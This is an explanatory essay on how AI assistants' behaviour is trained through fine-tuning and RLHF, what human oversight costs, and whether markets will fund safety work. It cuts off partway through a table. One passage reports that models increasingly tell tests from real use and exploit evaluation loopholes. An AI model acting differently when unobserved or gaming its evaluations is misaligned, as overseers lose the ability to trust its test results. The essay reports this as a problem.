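# Whether people will fund and oversee the work of shaping AI behaviour

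## How AI behaviour is shaped, and where people come in

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, and Claude, from its competitor Anthropic, both run on such models. So do many customer-service chatbots, which other businesses build by paying for access to the models. A model trained only to predict text is not a usable business assistant, so after this first, general stage developers train it further to act as they intend. This is called behavioural training. People write the rules for it, supply examples, compare answers, test the result and decide whether to release it. This work takes money and attention, and people disagree about whether companies, customers, charities and governments will supply enough of either.

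A customer might ask a travel company's chatbot, which sells and changes bookings, whether she can sue an airline that cancelled her flight and refuses a refund. A good reply would probably explain the usual refund rules in general terms, say that the chatbot cannot advise on a lawsuit, and refer her to someone who can. But a stricter company might want no legal content at all, so someone has to decide how the chatbot should reply before it can be trained to do so.

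### The stages, from raw text to a working chatbot

Developers start by gathering text from across the internet and filtering out duplicates and some of the harmful material. They then pre-train the model, adjusting its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting billions or trillions of examples. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result, called a base model, continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, gave George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar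 for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model that has had behavioural training, gave the name and the dates of his two terms and stopped. Given the travel customer's complaint, a base model might well add a second complaint from another passenger, since web pages often continue that way.

The next step is imitation, technically called supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers to sample requests, and the model trains on those. The standard early example is InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI built from an existing model, GPT-3, and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They used a screening test to hire 40 contractors, then trained the model on the contractors' answers to about 13,000 requests. Some requests came from OpenAI's customers, and the contractors wrote the rest. For the travel chatbot, a contractor would write the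 sort of reply described above. After enough examples, the model answers the customer in the right tone and at a sensible length, though it may still get the law wrong.

Writing excellent answers is slow, and for many requests it is easier to recognise a better answer than to write one. So developers collect preference data, which records which of two or more model answers a judge preferred. Suppose the model drafts three replies to the travel customer. Reply A assures her that she will win in court, B explains the general rule and refers her to a consumer advice service, and C refuses to discuss anything legal. Most judges would prefer B, but whether they would prefer C to A is less obvious. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also points out that a simple comparison may hide how strong the preference was. The record "B over A" is the same whether A was slightly clumsy or would have cost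 the customer her savings.

A second model, the reward model, then trains on these records until it can predict the judges' choices. It gives each answer a score r, and in the usual formulation, the Bradley–Terry model, the predicted chance that a judge prefers B to A is

1 / (1 + e^(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a two-point lead for B means a chance of about 88%. The reward model can score answers nobody has read, so a limited number of human judgments can be applied to a very large number of cases. The judges' mistakes are applied to those cases too. If the contractors overrated confident replies about refunds, the reward model would also score those replies too highly. Lambert describes the score as at best a proxy for what people want, and lists length bias among the known problems.

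In the reinforcement learning stage, the chatbot's model produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, so replies like B become common and replies like A become rare. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the earlier model, so the quantity to maximise is roughly r minus β times the drift, where β sets how strict the penalty is. The whole sequence is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it trains a model towards answers that people's recorded preferences favour. *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning reshapes attempts the model already makes and cannot reinforce one it never makes. If no draft ever refers the customer to an advice service, scoring cannot produce that reply, and a person has to go back and write the example.

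Current practice departs from this sequence in several ways. One popular method, direct preference optimization, adjusts the model directly from the comparisons, without a reward model. For mathematics and programming, developers can reward answers that pass an automatic check, and according to *What Broke & Why*, training for reasoning and for agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools) often skips preference tuning. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published training recipe, takes the prompts for its RLHF stage from a public preference dataset but does not use the preference labels, and an openly available reward model generates every reward. AI feedback, in which another model makes the judgments in place of a person, has also replaced part of the human comparison work. The travel example still needs people, because no automatic check can establish that a reply about a lawsuit was tactful,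 accurate and suitably limited. Somebody's judgment must still enter the process, even if it does so at an earlier stage than in 2022.

Bengio and colleagues describe developers as alternating between training and testing until the results meet their specifications. For the travel chatbot, testers would ask the refund question angrily, in Portuguese, and as a customer who claims to be a judge, and check the replies for invented laws. The travel company then adds its own instructions and perhaps a filter that blocks certain replies.

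Human work remains an expense after release, because the system needs monitoring. Staff read complaints, track failures and correct them. They might discover that customers mostly ask about insurance disputes, which nobody had thought to cover, and those cases become new examples and comparisons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that production systems rarely go through the pipeline only once, because developers keep updating the preference data, safety policies and reward models.

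### Four jobs for people

The phrase "human in the loop" covers any arrangement in which a person must judge, correct or approve what an AI system does, in training or in use. It groups together jobs that need different people and different amounts of time.

The developer's own staff mainly write down the intended behaviour. Anthropic published its version, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), in January 2026. It includes an example close to the travel case, in which an airline instructs its chatbot not to discuss the weather. The model should assume a legitimate business reason and tell the customer that it cannot discuss the subject. Whatever a business instructs, the model should by default be willing to tell users what it cannot help with, so that they can look elsewhere. But under the same document, spoiling an answer to a legal question through excessive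 caution also counts as a fault. These two demands leave plenty of room for reply B and some for reply C. At OpenAI, any employee can propose changes to the equivalent document, dozens have contributed text, and a group drawn from across the company approves the final wording (OpenAI, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). The travel company does a little of this job itself when it writes instructions for its chatbot.

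Contractors do most of the judging of outputs, with some help from staff and from users who rate the answers they get. This judging depends on written rules. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, which accompanied the first version in 2024, says the company intended the document as guidelines for researchers and "AI trainers" who work on RLHF. A contractor comparing two answers to a legal question, for example, uses a rule about legal advice to decide which is better. Written rules can also shape the model without a contractor. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic uses its constitution directly in training, including to rank responses. When people do the judging, it matters who they are. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that InstructGPT reflected the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather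 than "human values" more broadly.

People who check the finished system have to decide whether it is good enough, which comparing answers can't show because the better of two answers may still be bad. They also have to look for failures that no one asked about. Developers' staff do most of this checking. OpenAI, for instance, has released a set of test scenarios designed to cover as many statements in its Model Spec as possible with a small number of examples. Outside testers such as specialist firms, academics and government institutes do some of it where a developer gives them access, and a careful travel company would test the chatbot before its customers used it.

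The last job is approval. Managers at the developer decide whether to release a model, and managers at the travel company decide whether to put it in front of customers. Once the chatbot can act as well as talk, approval also applies to individual actions. If it proposes to accept a voucher on the customer's behalf, and accepting would end her claim to a refund, she should confirm first. How often to ask is a design problem. Askell and colleagues want the model to avoid irreversible steps, but they also say that checking in more than necessary on simple tasks makes it annoying.

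### What thorough alignment would add

The work described so far could produce a chatbot that is pleasant to use. "Thorough" alignment also requires the intended behaviour to hold in rare situations, over long tasks, and when nobody is watching.

Rare situations are hard to handle because training can only sample them. OpenAI concedes that no training process covers everything, and that real use includes many rare cases that appear only at scale. It adds that a model can also produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons. Suppose the travel chatbot has learned to suggest a lawyer whenever the word "court" appears. It would pass many tests, but if a customer wrote from a police station abroad without using that word, it might offer to change her return flight instead. To find this fault in advance, someone with relevant knowledge has to think of testing a case like hers.

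Long tasks are also harder to judge. A contractor can compare two paragraphs in about a minute, but if the chatbot spends a fortnight corresponding with the airline before settling the claim, a judge has to read all the correspondence to know whether it settled well. Reward models have trouble here too. The *Rufus-Air* recipe left agentic prompts out of its RLHF stage because the reward model could not reliably assess whether an answer had satisfied complex constraints. Longer tasks also raise the stakes because, as Bengio and colleagues note, agents act autonomously and people have less chance to step in before a failure does harm.

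Some AI behaviour goes unobserved. Askell and colleagues want Claude to behave consistently whether or not it appears to be under test, but the evidence suggests that this is not a safe assumption about models in general. Bengio and colleagues found that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could escape detection before release. A clean test record is weaker evidence if the system behaves differently with customers. Better evidence would require more realistic tests, more monitoring and research into how models work internally. These, together with security and behavioural training aimed at preventing harm, make up what is usually called safety work, although sources draw its boundary differently.

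Customers notice a rude answer from an AI at once, but they may never encounter its behaviour in rare situations, and they cannot see how it behaves when unobserved. Most of the argument about funding work on AI behaviour starts from this difference in what customers can see.

### The costs, and who might pay them

The alignment tax is what a developer gives up in performance, money or time to make a system behave as intended. If the travel company has a legally trained clerk read every draft reply about lawsuits, the tax is the clerk's wages and the twenty minutes that customers wait. If the clerk prevents enough bad advice to save the company more in compensation than she earns, the tax is negative, because good behaviour has made the product better.

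In the InstructGPT experiment, behavioural training both harmed and helped the model. After RLHF it did worse than GPT-3 on some public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French, a loss Ouyang and colleagues called an "alignment tax". They greatly reduced the loss by mixing some of the original text prediction back into the training, without lowering the contractors' approval. On requests from customers, the contractors preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Contractors who had produced none of the training data favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate. The benefits of behavioural training can therefore outweigh the losses. But the experiment measured how well a model followed everyday instructions, and it does not show how large the tax would be on rare cases or on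 two weeks of unsupervised work.

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, so the buyer and seller ignore it. Suppose a travel company's chatbot wrongly tells travellers that they may cancel their card payments to a small hotel after staying there. The chatbot's developer and the travel company still get paid, and the travellers get their money back, but the hotelier spends her week disputing the cancellations. She bought nothing from the developer and has no way to ask it for a better chatbot. Outsiders can also benefit, such as when one developer publishes a testing method and its competitors use it for free.

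The work has four obvious sources of funding. Developers can fund it from revenue or investment. Customers can contribute by paying higher prices or choosing the better-behaved product. Charities can make grants to researchers outside the companies, and governments can do the same or run their own testing institutes. There are four positions on whether all this will be enough, and a person can hold more than one.

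Optimists expect the market to fund this work, because well-behaved systems are better products and developers who neglect the work will lose customers. Others think competition leaves it underfunded, since developers in a race have reason to cut any work that buyers cannot see or that protects only people other than the buyers. A third group thinks machines must do most of the supervising, because AI output will be too plentiful and too difficult for people to check, however much is spent. A fourth thinks outside pressure must determine how much of the work is done, through laws, liability, insurers, auditors, investors, staff and public opinion, wherever these change what a developer does.

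## What the human work costs

All four positions depend partly on what human judgment costs. In published experiments, one judgment costs from less than a cent to about $86, mostly because some judgments take much longer than others.

### Cheap judgments

RLHF for language models grew out of work on simulated robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train behaviour that people can recognise but cannot easily demonstrate or define in a formula, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. A person watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. These choices trained a reward model while the robot practised. From 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot learned to flip, land upright and flip again. The researchers made these comparisons themselves. For most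 of the other tasks, they hired contractors, gave them a one- or two-sentence description, and got an answer every three to five seconds.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" estimated that, for its Atari video game experiments, 5,000 human judgments took about five hours and would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, or 0.7 cents each. Because the computing for one run already cost a similar amount, about $25, the paper concluded that there was little left to gain from using fewer judgments. But people had to keep providing judgments throughout training. When the team collected them all at the start, the program playing Pong, a simple tennis game, sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to score any, and its rallies went on indefinitely. In another game, Qbert, the program trained on human judgments never got past the first level, possibly because short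 clips of that game are confusing to watch.

By 2022 contractors were evaluating written answers, which take longer to judge than a two-second clip. To save time, Ouyang and colleagues asked each InstructGPT contractor to rank between four and nine answers to the same request. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the 33,000 requests in their comparison set would have produced roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs. Pairs from the same ranking give the reward model much of the same information, so ranking saves less time than the number of pairs suggests.

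Training also took little computing. Pre-training GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is a day at a thousand trillion operations per second). For the largest InstructGPT model, the imitation stage took 4.9 and the RLHF model took 60, together less than 2% of that. Ouyang and colleagues considered the whole cost, including data collection, modest next to pre-training. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. On requests that required sticking to a supplied text, InstructGPT invented information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%). Because even the smallest InstructGPT model had beaten the full-size GPT-3, Ouyang and colleagues concluded that further spending on alignment was more cost-effective than training larger models, at least for requests like their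 customers'.

Mixing text prediction back into training removed only part of the alignment tax. InstructGPT overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, but still trailed it on translation and two reading-comprehension tests. This concerned the team because developers may not adopt a method that greatly reduces performance.

Meta soon collected preference data on a larger scale, gathering more than a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches for the chatbot models in *Llama 2* (2023). If each took three minutes (a guess), that comes to 50,000 hours, or $1 million at $20 an hour. As the models improved, annotators more often marked pairs as nearly equal or said they were unsure. So Meta was probably learning less from each comparison while paying about the same for it.

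Simple human judgments are still cheap. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), 5,000 human labels for a study of hate speech on TikTok cost $416, or about eight cents each. GPT-5.2 cost less, labelling nearly 26,000 comments for $28. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) puts the cost of a machine-made preference pair at one to two cents.

### The market for experts

Developers now also pay for much harder work. Experts recruited by agencies write clinical cases, legal questions and mathematical problems hard enough to make a model fail, then correct its answer. In *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, Hornstein and Weinberg attribute rising sales at two of these agencies to AI firms' demand for lawyers, doctors and PhD holders who grade model answers.

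Mercor says it pays an average of $111 an hour, according to the Swedish news report *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* in Dagens PS. According to figures Mercor compiled from job sites, AI trainers in general average $31 an hour, and simple tasks pay $12 to $25. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* lists Mercor offers of up to $250 an hour for dermatologists and $150 for poets. A video editor in Houston took a Mercor job at up to $45 an hour and has spent about six months captioning clips and rating generated videos.

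On 4 December 2026, the job-board count in AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* showed advertised rates for law, medicine and finance ranging from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another. Some people earn much less than advertised. Dagens PS cites data labellers who describe pay as low as three euros an hour.

The agencies have become large businesses. Surge AI, whose customers include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, reportedly had $1.2 billion in revenue in 2024, according to TechCrunch's *Micro1, a Scale AI competitor, touts crossing $100M ARR*. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. About 91% of it came from companies that develop foundation models. The Information reported Mercor's figures after seeing a financial document, and 茄子 (2026) relays them in Chinese in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*.

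More recent figures are larger but less reliable. NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* reports that Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, claimed $3 billion in gross annualised revenue in November 2026. That figure is the latest month's $250 million multiplied by twelve, and Foody published it on the day Mercor announced a funding round. It also includes contractors' pay. Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*, citing Bloomberg, reports that contractors get 60–70% of what Mercor bills, so they received perhaps $150–175 million of that month's sales.

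Investors seem to expect the demand to last. The November round valued Mercor at $20 billion, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026). NDTV reports a Forbes estimate of about $24 billion for Surge, and a valuation of about $29 billion for Scale AI when Meta bought 49% of it in June 2025. These valuations do not depend only on demand from model developers, which Mercor forecasts will provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030. The rest would come from start-ups and large companies that want their own AI systems trained or tested.

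Human judgment appears to cost much less than computing. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on computing for research and training. Mercor's sales to all its model-developer customers came to about $560 million in the first half of 2026. The comparison is loose because Mercor is only one supplier and Epoch AI's estimate relies partly on press reports of projections. Epoch AI could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses, and its breakdown does not list spending on human data separately.

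Revenue is also a poor guide to the share of judging that people still do, because a bill for human expertise can include a fair amount of machine work. Mercor requires contractors to install time-tracking software, partly to stop them from using AI to critique the AI, and a spokeswoman told Mint that the company had caught some doing it. Mercor itself spends three times as much on running models as on its employees' salaries, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026).

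Some of the money goes into training environments. These are simulated software, such as a mock airline booking system, in which an agent attempts a task and a program checks the result. In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, a start-up that designs them (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*). Some researchers expect environments to replace human feedback in certain settings. The costs differ because people build the environment once and each later attempt costs only computing. But the program can check only what its builders thought to specify. In a mock booking system, it could confirm that a refund reached the right account, but it would be harder to check whether the agent had been honest with the airline.

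*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test set from OpenAI, gives some idea of how much human work one realistic task takes. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks from their own work, such as reports and spreadsheets, and a finished answer to each. Every task then went through about five human reviews. In the published subset, one task took an expert 404 minutes on average, worth $361 at median wages, and grading an answer cost $86. If each review took as long as grading, a single task would cost about $800, excluding any software built around it. This is a rough guess, and median wages probably understate what such experts charge.

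### How the cost grows with the task

The following illustration uses round numbers. Suppose an expert costs $100 an hour. A ten-minute check then costs about $17, and a million of them cost about $17 million. Now suppose that each output stands for 16 hours of human work and that checking takes a quarter of that. One check costs $400, and a million cost $400 million. In general,

cost = N × s × c × h × w

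where N is the number of outputs, s the share of them that people check, h the hours of human work in each, c the checking time as a fraction of h, and w the hourly pay. As long as c stays fixed, the bill rises in proportion to the length of the task.

The assumption of a quarter fits the GDPval data fairly well. Reviewing took 109 minutes on average, which is 27% of the 404 minutes that experts reported for doing the work. Each judgment took about 1,800 times as long as the Atari judgments of 2017, at six or seven times the hourly pay. The 27% could easily be too low for oversight, though, because the graders were choosing the best of two or more pieces of work, and confirming that a piece has no serious fault probably takes longer.

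Careful grading is expensive even for a modest test. OpenAI took three answers from each model on each of 220 tasks and had three experts grade each answer, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. At $86 per comparison, that is about $170,000 per model, or $1.2 million for the seven models in the study. The true cost may be lower, since the $86 figure comes from experts grading a task for the first time, and they presumably got quicker.

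Changing the assumptions in the illustration changes the bill enormously:

| Assumption, for a million outputs | Cost of one check | Checks | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ten-minute check | $17 | 1,000,000 | $17 million |
| 16-hour task, check takes a quarter as long | $400 | 1,000,000 | $400 million |
| Same, but people check 1 in 100 | $400 | 10,000 | $4 million |
| Same, but automatic tests settle 90% | $400 | 100,000 | $40 million |
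| Tests settle 90%, and the rest take twice as long to check | $800 | 100,000 | $80 million |
| 16-hour task, check takes 1% as long | $16 | 1,000,000 | $16 million |
| 16-hour task, check takes as long as the task | $1,600 | 1,000,000 | $1.6 billion |

Sampling saves the most money and works well for common faults, but it can miss rare ones. If 5% of outputs have a certain fault, 10,000 checks will measure that rate precisely. The chance of finding a fault in n random checks is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is how often it occurs. For a fault in one output out of 10,000, a sample of 10,000 gives a 63% chance. For one in 100,000, the chance is below 10%, although about ten of the million outputs would have it. Raising the 63% chance to 95% would take about 30,000 checks and cost $12 million, and 97% of the outputs would still go out without a human check. These chances also depend on the checker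 recognising the fault on sight.

Automatic tests can reduce the number of human checks without leaving most outputs unexamined. They help most with work that has a definite right answer, such as a calculation or a program with clear requirements. However, the outputs they cannot judge are likely to be the difficult ones, so the table includes a case where the remaining checks take twice as long. Somebody also has to write the tests and notice when a model passes them without doing the job.

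The ratio c matters as much as anything else in the formula. Some work is far easier to check than to do. A person might spend two days finding the cause of a software fault and ten minutes confirming the repair. At that ratio, a million 16-hour tasks take no longer to check than a million short replies. Other work, such as the travel chatbot's fortnight of letters to the airline, is not much quicker to check than to do. Anyone who expects human oversight to stay affordable as tasks get longer is in effect assuming that c will fall or that checking a sample will be good enough.

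There is also the question of what checking does to the savings that make AI attractive in the first place. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated this for GPT-5, whose work the graders preferred to the human expert's 39% of the time. Counting only the price of running the model, GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper than the expert. They then assumed that an expert reviews each answer and redoes the task whenever the answer is not good enough. The expected cost is

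model + review + (1 − 0.39) × human work

or roughly $1 + $86 + $220 = $307, against $361 for an expert working alone. The 474-fold advantage shrinks to 1.18-fold. For GPT-4o, which won only 12.5% of the time, the arrangement cost more than using no AI at all.

Better models reduce the cost of redoing work, but not the cost of reviewing it. On the same figures, a model whose answer was always good enough would be only about four times cheaper than the expert, because nearly all the remaining cost would be the $86 review. Dropping the review would restore the 474-fold saving, so the temptation to skip it grows as models improve. However, the calculation leaves out the cost of disastrous mistakes. When other experts examined the answers on which GPT-5 had lost, they rated about 3% catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong.

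### What more money does not buy

Judges often disagree, and paying them more does not necessarily help. InstructGPT's training contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group that had passed no screening test agreed 77.3% of the time. In an earlier project on summarising text, researchers judging the same comparisons agreed about 73% of the time. GDPval's graders agreed 71% of the time, although they had years of experience in the relevant occupation and often spent over an hour on a comparison. The tasks differ too much to compare strictly, but these figures do not show that expertise and time bring agreement on harder work.

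Extra judges help when disagreement comes from carelessness. If every comparison has a right answer and judges make mistakes independently, 73% agreement means that each judge is right about 84% of the time. A majority of three would then be right about 93% of the time, at three times the cost. Ouyang and colleagues mostly used one contractor per comparison to save money. In the 16-hour illustration, a panel of three would raise the price of a check from $400 to $1,200.

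But some disagreements have no right answer that a majority vote could find. In the travel example, one judge might prefer the reply that refuses all legal questions because it is safe, while another might dislike it because it doesn't help the customer. Hiring 50 more judges would give a more precise measure of the split but wouldn't resolve it. Ouyang and colleagues add that the average preference may be the wrong target when an answer mainly affects a minority, whose members' views might deserve more weight. Someone at the developer has to decide whose preferences the model should follow.

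The same difficulty affects automatic graders. OpenAI's grader for GDPval agreed with human experts 66% of the time, only five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. OpenAI still recommends human experts for grading and does not consider the automatic grader a full substitute.

The supply of experts is also limited. Foody told Fast Company, according to Dagens PS, that demand from AI developers was three to four times what Mercor could supply. He has an interest in describing a shortage, but Mercor already has more than 100,000 people in its network and recruited 30,000 of them in 2025. Higher pay can draw doctors and lawyers away from other work, but it cannot quickly produce more people in a field that takes a decade to learn. For some questions, only a few dozen people in the world could judge the answer.

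Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester, trains models for Surge. He writes problems he is convinced no model will solve for two years, enters them into the latest version of ChatGPT, and gets an answer within half an hour. He can check the answers because he chose the problems. If a model produced a proof outside his specialty, Surge would have to find someone who could follow it and pay whatever that person charged.

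## The view that the market will pay for good behaviour

Optimists about the market argue that developers have a reason to make models behave well even if they care only about sales, because a model that ignores instructions, invents facts or embarrasses its buyer is a worse product and will sell less. For example, a company that pays an expert $86 to review each of a model's answers, as in the GDPval calculation, has an obvious reason to pay more for a model that needs less reviewing.

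### Good behaviour as part of the product

In the travel example, reply A promises the customer that she would win in court. If she sues and loses, the travel company gets a complaint and perhaps a claim for compensation. If she gets reply C, which refuses to discuss anything legal, she phones the company and an employee spends fifteen minutes explaining the refund rules. Both replies cost the company money, so it would rather buy a chatbot that gives reply B. Optimists see this as a reason to leave the matter to buyers, because buyers lose money from both recklessness and excessive caution, while an outside authority might punish only recklessness.

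The alignment tax on a piece of work can be written as a sum:

tax = cost of the work + profit lost through weaker performance − profit gained through better behaviour

Suppose extra training on refund questions costs the developer $5 million. It also makes the model slightly worse at translation, which loses $1 million in profit, but it brings in $9 million from travel companies. The tax is then minus $3 million, and the developer will do the work without being asked. RLHF is the standard example of a negative tax, because contractors strongly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3.

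The alignment tax can be negative for all the work developers have done so far and still be positive for the next piece of work. The first few thousand examples turned a text predictor into an assistant, while a few thousand more might correct one reply in ten thousand. The optimistic view depends on this further work being profitable too.

### Windfalls and safety start-ups

Some optimists accept that many safety measures will never pay for themselves, and suggest looking for the ones that will. They call such a measure an alignment windfall, meaning an investment that a company expects both to help keep advanced AI under control and to raise its profits within about a year.

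A company that sells an AI research assistant to scientists could have one large model write the whole answer, or it could split the job into steps: find the relevant papers, extract each result, check it against the paper, then combine the results. Splitting the job keeps every step small enough for a person to check, which safety researchers want. It should also make the answers more accurate, which the scientists will pay for because they stake their reputations on them. Interpretability tools, which let engineers examine what happens inside a model, may also have both commercial and safety value, since they could help find ordinary bugs as well as concealed aims.

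Companies can only choose among the methods they know about, and start-ups rarely plan more than a few months ahead. So a researcher who finds and publicises a method that is both more careful and more profitable could change what many companies do without asking any of them to make a sacrifice. People can also make careful methods more profitable than careless ones. A law can make carelessness expensive, and good engineers can refuse to work for careless employers. With these additions, the argument becomes partly a case for outside pressure rather than a case for leaving the market alone.

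Relying on windfalls has some problems. A company that finds a profitable method has a reason to hide it from competitors. The one-year horizon also excludes a lot of work, such as research on faults that may appear only in much more capable models. Some sceptics think windfalls could make matters worse. Visible faults are one of the few things slowing the spread of AI, so a method that removes them may let developers release more powerful systems sooner, with the invisible faults still there.

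The case for safety start-ups applies similar reasoning to companies that sell safety as a product. Such a company might monitor another business's agents, test its chatbot before release, or block jailbreaks, which are requests designed to get around a model's rules. Advocates often concede that markets price safety badly, but argue that a company can still raise more money than a charity, attract staff by offering shares, and learn from its sales whether anyone wants its product. A researcher on a grant has no sales to go by and can spend years on a tool that nobody uses.

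Advocates also compare AI to card payments, where the shop's terminal, the payment processor, the card network and the bank can each check for fraud. A request to the travel chatbot similarly passes through several companies' systems, and any of them could stop a harmful action. A government can also more easily require companies to buy a monitoring product once a good one is on sale.

A start-up has to sell what its customers want. A travel company will pay for a monitor that stops its chatbot from promising refunds it doesn't owe. It has much less reason to pay for one that stops the chatbot from telling travellers to cancel their payments to a hotel after staying there. If investors press the start-up for growth, it will build the monitor that sells. Advocates reply that changing products is often good for a start-up, because the original idea may have been useless. That is a fair point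 about business, but hotels would still have no protection against chatbots that give this advice.

### Anthropic's race to the top

Anthropic is the best-known company to claim that safety helps sell AI models. According to Fortune, its founders left OpenAI partly because they thought it put too much emphasis on commercial products over safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the magazine that the company then found "synergies" between its safety work and building models that businesses would want. "Businesses value trust and reliability," he said. In an information sheet for business customers, Anthropic presents its safety methods as reasons to buy. These methods include training on written principles and a policy of matching safeguards to a model's capabilities.

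Anthropic also hopes to influence its competitors. Its *Making AI systems you can rely on* lists "Ignite a race to the top on safety" among the company's values, and adds that "the market agrees" about the importance of reliable and secure systems. The race would start when one developer adopts a costly practice, such as promising certain tests before every release. If customers and job applicants prefer that developer, its competitors have to copy the practice or lose them. Once they all do, the practice no longer puts the first developer at a disadvantage, and that developer can adopt another.

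Other leading developers now have safety frameworks similar to Anthropic's. But *Two Anthropics*, an analysis of the company updated in August 2026, points out that shared regulatory pressure could explain the resemblance as well as market pressure could. The case for market pressure would be stronger if competitors had lost customers for lacking practices that no regulator was asking for, and had then copied them. A published framework is also easier to copy than the work behind it.

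In October 2026 Anthropic filed a prospectus, which describes a company's business and risks to potential investors before it sells shares to the public. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, reported on a draft that Reuters had seen in September. In it, Anthropic said it believed "the market will reward" reliable, trustworthy and secure AI. This is more cautious than the version in its list of values, which claims that the reward has already arrived. Anthropic also called safety work "resource-intensive", described the returns on it as unclear, and said it had to divide limited funds between safety, computing power and expensive staff.

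In the October filing, Anthropic also listed safety as a commercial risk, acknowledging that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with competitors that lack similar constraints, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. More than 80% of the company's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, so delaying a release for extra testing could be expensive. Anthropic also warned that the differences between advanced models may narrow. Buyers choosing among equally capable models could then give more weight to trustworthiness. But Yeni Şafak cites Morningstar data showing a 97% fall in the price of AI text processing since the end of 2024, and lower prices may leave developers with less money for safety work.

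A prospectus is weak evidence either way, because the company wants to attract investors but also lists risks thoroughly in case those investors later sue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company tried to sound as normal as possible and so played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also reads the filing as a commitment to slow down only if the whole industry does, although Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its competitors do.

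Anthropic's legal structure suggests that its founders did not want to rely on customers alone. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation. It must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and the purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake can generally elect a majority of the board. If customers paid for all the safety worth having, the company would have little to balance. These arrangements may be weaker than they look, since Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

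### Tsoy's model of safety investment

How much safety training would companies pay for if they cared only about profit? Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, answers this with a mathematical model of one AI provider and several competing firms that buy access from it. The example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give unqualified legal advice about cancelled bookings. Events happen in this order:

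1. The provider chooses how much safety training to give its model.
2. Each agency bargains with the provider over the fee for access, and they divide the gain from the deal according to their bargaining power.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add to its own chatbot.
4. The agencies compete. Each decides how much to sell, and prices adjust until customers buy all of it.

Everyone looks ahead, so the provider chooses its training in step 1 knowing how the agencies will respond. Safety matters to an agency because accidents damage its reputation or lead to penalties. In simplified form, the agency's cost of serving one customer is

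c = a + b/n^β

Here n is the amount of safety training, measured in examples. The cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model, including the agency's ordinary expenses, is a. The extra cost at the starting level, where n is 1, is b, and β sets how quickly training reduces it. The agency's own examples count in full. The provider's are less relevant to travel, so P of them add only P^ρ to n, where ρ is between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.5, 10,000 examples from the provider add as much to n as 100 of the agency's own, but every agency benefits from them.

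Suppose a is $2, b is $1 and β is 0.5, and the agency handles a million bookings:

| Safety examples (n) | Cost per booking | Saving over the row above, for a million bookings |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | $3.00 | |
| 100 | $2.10 | $900,000 |
| 10,000 | $2.01 | $90,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $2.001 | $9,000 |

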